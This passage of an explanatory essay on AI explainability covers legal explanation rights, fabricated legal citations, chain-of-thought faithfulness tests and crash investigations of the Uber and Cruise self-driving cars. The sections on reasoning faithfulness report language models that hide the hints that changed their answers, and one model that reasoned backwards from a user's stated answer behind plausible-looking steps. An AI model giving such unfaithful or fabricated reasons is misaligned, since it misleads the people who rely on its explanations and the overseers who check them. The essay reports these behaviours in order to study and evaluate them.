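The CORELS list predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has no record. It predicts that a woman of the same age with no record won't be. The rule may be accurate enough on average, but a 19-year-old man could fairly object that a court shouldn't hold his age and sex against him. Like COMPAS, the list also has much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people, although it doesn't use race as an input.

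A readable rule gives him something specific to challenge. He can argue that the law forbids treating men and women differently here, or that the court should drop the rule for people with no prior offences. Researchers can then test how dropping it would affect accuracy. With COMPAS, he could learn from the documentation that his age counts, but not how much being young raised his score. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave fairness as one example of incompleteness, and the CORELS list shows why, since nobody programmed the algorithm to reject rules that are accurate but unacceptable.

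### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that seriously affect someone. The person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Even when the model is a black box, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

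In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked why, the agency said little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

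An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to give CK a better explanation, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

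The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The agency also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

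The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation. If the agency's score depended mainly on CK's address, an explanation about her income would be false even if it predicted most people's scores correctly. But the judgment doesn't give CK the expert's list of other scores, so she may be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful. She would have to rely on a court or the data protection authority to check.

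Telling someone how different data would have changed a decision also has limits. Suppose CK learns that she would have got the contract if she had earned €200 more a month. This may be true, and she can check whether the agency had her income right. But perhaps she would also have got it if she had lived in another district. If the agency tells her only about income, she won't learn that her address counted against her, which is the reason she would most want to contest. Rudin also worries that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from one person to another.

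A company can produce such an explanation without interpreting its model, by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. Whether the person gets a useful reason depends on which facts the company varies and which results it discloses.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that countries may not decide the matter in advance. In the American cases, Loomis never saw the formula, and the Houston judge was prepared to leave the trade secrets protected and forbid decisions based on them. A European court, by contrast, can examine the method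 itself and give the person the part they need.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves a gap when a human makes the final decision after seeing a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. Its current wording, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to decisions based on output from certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and they consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

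Such systems include some used in law enforcement and the administration of justice and, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in credit cases like CK's it will probably matter most when an employee has made the decision. Article 86 may also require less than the GDPR does. A bank could perhaps say that an employee refused the loan because of a low score and high debts, without explaining how the model calculated the score.

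It is unclear when people can start to use this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most of the duties attached to those systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems Article 86 covers. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86 itself, and the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. On a literal reading, the right therefore already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

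The amended Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that buys a scoring system in 2026 and never substantially redesigns it might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require one when the system decides alone.

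## Law: legal analysis written by language models

A language model writes out reasons for its legal conclusions even if nobody asks for them, whereas a defendant who receives a risk score has to ask someone else for the reasons behind it. Suppose a landlord keeps a deposit because the tenant moved out without notice, and the tenant's lawyer asks a model whether this is legal. The model drafts a memo concluding that it isn't, citing a 2014 appeal court ruling for a tenant in the same situation.

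The lawyer needs to know whether the 2014 decision exists and whether it supports the memo's conclusion. She can check both by finding the decision in a legal database and reading it, without knowing anything about the model. She may also want to know whether the decision led the model to its conclusion, which she can't learn from the database. The model might instead have reached that conclusion because she said she represents the tenant, and then looked for a decision to match.

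If a tenant's lawyer only wants precedents, the model's reasons for choosing them hardly matter, because she will read the decisions herself. The greater danger is that the model misses a decision that favours the landlord, and a second search is the best way to find it. If she wants to predict the ruling to decide whether to settle, her firm can judge the model by comparing its past predictions with what courts decided. An accurate model might rely on which judge has the case. That would explain its prediction, but she couldn't use it as an argument in court.

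### Invented citations

The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, seemed to show that a bankruptcy could extend the deadline.

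Several people could have caught the mistake before the judge ruled. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer that it was. This didn't verify the case, because the same model had made it up. A search in a legal database would have exposed the mistake. Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the citations. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. When the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, they filed texts that also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

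Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It contained 1,352 cases in late April 2026. By 12 October it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal-AI vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day, though some of the added decisions may date from before late April. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

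These counts don't show how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting the errors. But the problem has outlasted the early models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year despite predictions that better models or court sanctions would reduce it. According to Medeiros and Ross in *AI in Litigation*, a California law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require lawyers to personally verify every citation they file.

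### Real cases that don't support the claim

A lawyer who checks only that a decision exists can still mislead the court. A real decision may come from another state, concern a different kind of dispute, or have been overruled by a higher court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invention is only the simplest kind of failure, and that what matters is whether the authority supports the particular claim, given factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

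Legal research companies use retrieval-augmented generation to try to keep models from making things up. Software first searches a library of real documents, then gives the model the relevant passages to write from. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations on this basis. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the claim in 2024. They wrote over 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it.

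LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) counted 65% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 42% of Westlaw's as accurate. Some of the remaining answers were incomplete rather than hallucinated. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks five questions of a tool with a 17% hallucination rate has about a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

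A model that searches real documents can still use the wrong ones. In one answer, a tool relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", which sounds like the term in the question but has an unrelated meaning. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, which gives this example, notes that the study predates two newer products, Protégé from Lexis and CoCounsel from Westlaw. The study's figures are out of date, but newer products haven't eliminated errors. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

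A more recent evaluation was more favourable to the tools. In *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI gave 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialised products and a group of lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other and above the lawyers. One of the products, Alexi, was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%, according to Alexi's press release on Business Wire.

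With 200 questions, chance alone could shift each of these scores by about six points, so the test can't show which product is best. Alexi's lead over the lawyers is only slightly larger than chance could explain. At 80% accuracy, one answer in five is still wrong in some way. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders didn't take part, so the results can't show whether the Lexis and Westlaw products have improved.

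LLRX describes fairly steady improvement from one generation of models to the next. In an early study of general-purpose models, Llama 2 hallucinated on 88% of legal questions, GPT-3.5 on 69% and GPT-4 on 58%. But *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in a later study of eight generations of ChatGPT models, citation errors did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

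*From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives reason to treat all these comparisons carefully, because the studies measure different things. Some count errors, while another asked law professors to choose between answers from AI and from other professors. The professors doing the choosing generally preferred the AI answers, but a reader can prefer an answer even if it contains a false citation.

Software can help with the checking, though it needs supervision too. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into citations to make a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, then asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working step by step with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures count errors the same way, only about 41% of its warnings were correct, since

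precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 would catch 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. A lawyer could read every citation it flagged, but 16 errors would remain among those it passed. People who represent themselves are at a further disadvantage because they may be unable to afford the databases that contain the decisions.

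### Testing whether the written argument is the real one

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

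Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 75 of those 300. The faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 700 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected them. Some of the 300 answers might have changed even without the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published results from this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Much newer models have replaced them, so these rates don't apply directly to the models lawyers use in late 2026.

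The result of this test can depend on how the hints are worded. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later version, used six kinds of hint, including one that attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, one that gave the letter the automated grader supposedly expected, and one presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. For each question, all six pointed to the same wrong answer so that they could be compared fairly. These hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may make models both follow and mention them more often. A higher rate on this test therefore wouldn't prove that newer models are more faithful.

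*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B more closely and find arguments that persuade it to choose B. Its reasoning would omit the hint but correctly describe the rest. This is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation. For a lawyer, though, the omission may be what matters. If a model found arguments for the tenant only because her lawyer hoped to win, an honest memo should include a warning that the model didn't look as hard for arguments on the other side.

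Looking inside a model can sometimes show whether it reasoned its way to a conclusion or started from the conclusion and worked backwards. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, and they looked like an ordinary calculation. But the attribution graph of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing an intermediate value that would give 4. Nobody can yet reliably analyze a ten-page memo this way, but a law firm can test whether a hint affects a model's analysis by giving it the same facts twice, once as the tenant's lawyer and once as the landlord's, and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

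### When good reasons are enough

There is a serious case for ignoring how a model reached its legal conclusion. A judge writes an opinion to show the parties and other courts that the law supports her ruling, not to record her thoughts. She may have sympathised with a tenant before she found a precedent in the tenant's favour, but an appeal court will ask whether the precedent supports her ruling, not when she found it. On this view, a model's memo is good if its authorities are real and its argument is valid, however the model reached its conclusion. This fits Krishnan's distinction between the cause of a conclusion and its justification.

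This argument is most convincing when the law clearly favours one side, because a bad motive doesn't make valid reasoning invalid. In a close case, a capable writer can find sound reasons for either result, and may choose between them because of something the opinion never mentions.

Suppose a court uses a model to draft rulings in 200 close disputes over tenants' deposits. Half the tenants have foreign-sounding names, and the cases are otherwise alike. The drafts favor 60 of the 100 tenants with familiar names but only 40 of the others. Every draft cites real decisions and gives a respectable argument, so each might survive an appeal. But about 20 tenants lost because of their names, and none of them could tell this from their own ruling.

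Courts already examine whether stated reasons are genuine when they suspect discrimination. Under *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 decision of the US Supreme Court, a prosecutor accused of excluding jurors because of their race must give another reason, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the prosecutors had given plausible reasons for removing Black jurors. Years later, the defence obtained the prosecutors' notes, in which the Black jurors' names were highlighted. The Supreme Court ruled for the defendant because the notes showed that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

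A user's instructions to a model, like a prosecutor's notes, can reveal that a conclusion came before the reasons for it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer who wrote an expert report for 3M in a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston. His ChatGPT history ran to about 350 pages and included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", though the engineering in his report might still have been sound. The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M. In another case, a federal magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's prompts as part of her methodology, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

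Reading the prompts can't reveal an influence from the model's training, such as a bias about names. But people can rerun a model with one fact changed, which they can't do with a judge. If the court suspects that names matter, it can swap them in all 200 cases and count how many rulings change. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, but someone has to think of testing names, and a model could respond to something nobody has suspected, such as a tenant's spelling. Looking inside the model might suggest what else to test, as reading the pneumonia model did with asthma.

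A court's need to know how a model produced a text therefore depends on what the text is for. A lawyer who uses a memo as a list of arguments to check can mostly ignore how the model produced it. If a model's draft effectively decides the case, the court needs to know how the model reached its conclusion, even if the reasons in the draft are sound. The EU's right to an explanation also concerns the method actually applied to someone's data, so a good argument written afterwards wouldn't satisfy it.

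### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule may not cover AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert. For example, a witness might press a button in facial recognition software and report a match without knowing how the software works.

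Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, published a first version for comment in August 2025. Many people found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also raises the concern that the cost of experts would favour richer parties.

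The committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. A party would ordinarily have to give the other side notice and provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof. According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and presenting validation studies with a low error rate.

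The draft would therefore let testing substitute for interpretability, much as London recommends for medicine. The note's criteria are whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent evaluators had access to the system and whether its output can be reproduced. But as with risk scores, average reliability is little help to someone who thinks the system is wrong about him, and he can't cross-examine it. He could ask a language model for its reasons, but the hint tests show why a court shouldn't treat the reply as testimony about what the model computed.

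The rule wouldn't cover a lawyer's brief, which is argument rather than evidence. Nor would it help defendants like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence don't apply to sentencing, even in federal court. For briefs, a separate committee has considered adding a certification about AI to Rule 11, which already makes lawyers responsible for what they file. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee's agenda materials for October 2026 recommended against this on the grounds that courts already have the powers they need.

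Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it for now and would have to publish the revised draft for comment again before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts reports that invited experts at a hearing on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

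## Self-driving: explaining crashes and checking driving models

A lawyer can check a model's memo before filing it, but a self-driving car acts on its software's output within a fraction of a second. People can examine the software before allowing it on the road, or examine its records after a crash. How much they can learn depends on how engineers designed the software.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the ten seconds before the crash, and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

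Uber's software was modular, meaning it worked in stages. The perception stage combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The prediction stage estimated where each object would go, and the planning stage then chose the car's speed and steering.

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

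| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
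| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman early enough to stop. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

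The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 140 feet to stop. If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly at that point, it could have stopped the car with about 100 feet to spare.

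The car had only about 70 feet left when it detected an emergency. The software then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. If the car had started braking at once, within the same braking limits, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

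Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but that record gave little information about what the software would do when someone crossed the road there with a bicycle at night. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to let the car brake as hard as its limits permitted when it could no longer avoid a collision.

Investigators found these faults without looking inside a neural network. They read the human-readable data that each stage had passed to the next and compared it with the rules for prediction and braking. The record shows that the label kept changing, but not why.

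The software fault only partly explains the death. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had no adequate way to keep operators alert.

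### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi with no one on board, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined Exponent's findings with a law firm's report on the company's response. He shows that the robotaxi's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It did so well before the first collision, and nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her. But the software didn't check whether two other road users might hit each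 other, so the robotaxi kept going.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The software mostly lost track of her about a second later, although a camera had recorded the collision. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented it. The robotaxi sent its first braking command about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

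Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the software made after the impact: it failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped again only when the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

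Exponent found no broken hardware and no software failure in the usual sense. The components worked as designed, but the designers hadn't planned for this situation. As in Tempe, investigators could see this because the software produced labels, tracks and predictions that they could compare with the video. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging without improving any of those components, by making the car wait for a remote operator's approval before moving again after hitting someone.

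A good record is of little use to outsiders if the company controls it. Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first report to the US road safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the company had also failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, notes that the published technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redactions even cover which way the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

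### Models without readable stages

Many developers are moving from modular software to end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, explains that this approach is attractive because engineers can train the whole system together on large amounts of driving data, without designing by hand what one stage should pass to the next.

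The Tempe crash shows why they might want this. The hand-written rule that discarded the woman's history helped connect perception to prediction. A single network needn't contain such a rule, but it also needn't produce the labels and predicted paths that let investigators find the fault. If such a network had been driving the Volvo, its record would contain the sensor data, the planned path and a great many activations. Investigators could see that the car had planned to drive straight on, but they couldn't easily tell whether the network had failed to detect the woman, mistaken her for something harmless, or expected her to stop.

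### Braking because the brake light is on

Developers often train end-to-end models to imitate recorded human drivers. The network learns to predict the driver's actions from sensor data, but it may rely on something that accompanies the driver's decision without causing it.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can learn to brake when the light is on. A driver brakes because of a hazard, and braking turns on the light, so the network has mistaken an effect for a cause. They call this causal misidentification, and other researchers call it causal confusion.

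Testing on more recordings of human driving may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes ten episodes of braking, each ten frames long. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after she stops. A rule that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong only in the first frame of each episode and the first frame after the episode ends. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is right in 98% of frames. But a car that uses the rule will never start braking, because its light can't come on until it brakes.

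Like the X-ray models that recognised a hospital, the network has learned a shortcut. It fails here because the car's own actions now determine what its camera sees. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with information about the car's past movements and one without.

| | With past movements | Without past movements |
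|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the distances. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a related fault called the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a stopped car usually stays stopped in the next frame, so a model can learn to stay stopped because it is already stopped.

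The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose doesn't require anyone to interpret the network. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros marking which of them the network may use. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input by its one or zero, which removes the unwanted inputs. The researchers then let different versions drive and keep the choice of inputs that works best. They can also ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. For example, if the light is on and the road is clear, a human driver won't brake, which shows that the light isn't a cause of braking.

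This works well when the inputs are few and separate. Ten inputs give 1,024 possible choices of G, and 30 give more than a billion. In a camera image, the brake light is a few pixels among millions, so someone first has to divide the image into meaningful parts. Looking inside the network could help by showing that it responds to the dashboard. A developer could then cover the dashboard and see whether the car still brakes.

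### Making end-to-end models readable

Developers can recover some of what modular software recorded by adding auxiliary outputs. They train the network to report the objects and lanes it detects as well as the path it plans. Investigators of a crash like the one in Tempe could then see whether the network had reported a pedestrian. They could also train probes to look for information the network doesn't report, such as whether it predicted that she would stop.

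Auxiliary outputs have the same weakness as probes, since they may correctly identify a pedestrian even when the network plans its path from other information. But in Uber's software, the planning stage received predictions from earlier stages, so a wrong prediction could explain a wrong plan.

A third method is to have the model write its reasons. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, which means it takes in camera images, writes text and then produces an action. It might write that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers, then plan a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video clips with written reasons that link a driving decision to something visible in the scene.

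Writing reasons seems to have made the model drive somewhat better. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17% for a similar model that planned paths without reasons. It came too close to another road user in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4% for the other model. NVIDIA describes this as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one fewer close encounter, which is well within the margin of error. Better driving also doesn't show that the written reasons are the model's real reasons.

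### Do the reasons match the driving?

NVIDIA checked whether the reasons agreed with the path. A program converted each path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared these with the decision in the text. To improve different qualities of a small version of Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

| What the training rewarded | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Reasons match path | Average path error | Close encounters |
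|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons that match the path | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, plus safe driving | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasons, another AI model gave them much higher grades, but they matched the driving less often. Judging a car's explanations just by reading them could therefore mislead people. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the driving raised that agreement to 85%. However, a model could earn this reward by first choosing a path for any reason and then writing text to match.

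Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at NVIDIA, make this objection in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They argue that agreement between reasons and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also had a person compare the reasons from two versions of Alpamayo in 200 scenes. One version was trained only by imitation, and the other also had reinforcement learning. The second version often planned better paths even where its reasons were no better, or were worse, which suggests that at least some of the improvement didn't come through the reasons.

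Researchers can test whether the text affects the path by changing the text and keeping the images the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They rewrote the reasons to give a different decision and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the movement caused by merely rewording the text. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table shows their results for both Alpamayo models and for AutoVLA, another driving model, on the same set of real driving scenes.

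| | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after changing the decision in the text | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 0.26 m |
| Average shift after blanking the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m | 2.58 m |
| Path goes left or right as the text states | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 | 66 of 74 |

Changing the text had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison makes the text's effect look small, because a car that suddenly loses its cameras should change its plans a great deal. For Alpamayo-1.5, the new decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

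More troublingly, both Alpamayo models went in the direction they had stated only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The test may be a little unfair, because it was based only on which side the path ended on. A car that moves slightly left around a truck on a right-hand bend will still end up on the right. But if the stated direction affected the path much, the paths labelled left and right should have ended further apart on average. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median end positions were one centimetre apart.

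AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the decision stated in its written reasoning, but changing that decision in the text had little effect on the path. Deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as changing the decision did. The stated reasons may therefore describe the path accurately but have little to do with what determined it. An investigator who checked only whether the text matched the driving would trust those reasons more than the experiment justifies.

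*VLADriveBench* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of Alpamayo-1.5. In a driving simulator, researchers inserted text about a car ahead that wasn't there. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 metres less than without the text. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker. The simulator looked unlike the model's training data, and Alpamayo-1.5 sometimes stopped for speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, so the size of the effect may differ on real roads. Together with the results from Manalu and colleagues, this suggests that the text somewhat influences Alpamayo-1.5, perhaps its speed more than its steering.

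Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The erased objects no longer appeared in the models' reasons, so the reasons did depend on the images. But the models' new paths didn't always match their new reasons.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies whether a car could check, while driving, that its text agrees with its path. A mismatch might be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the text or the path is wrong. The check would miss any case where the text fits the path but had no part in producing it.

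### How many miles are enough?

A regulator could ignore the reasons and ask only how often the cars crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out what this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of driving n miles without one is

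P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than average, this chance has to be at most 5% for a fleet with exactly the average rate. Setting e^(−r × n) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

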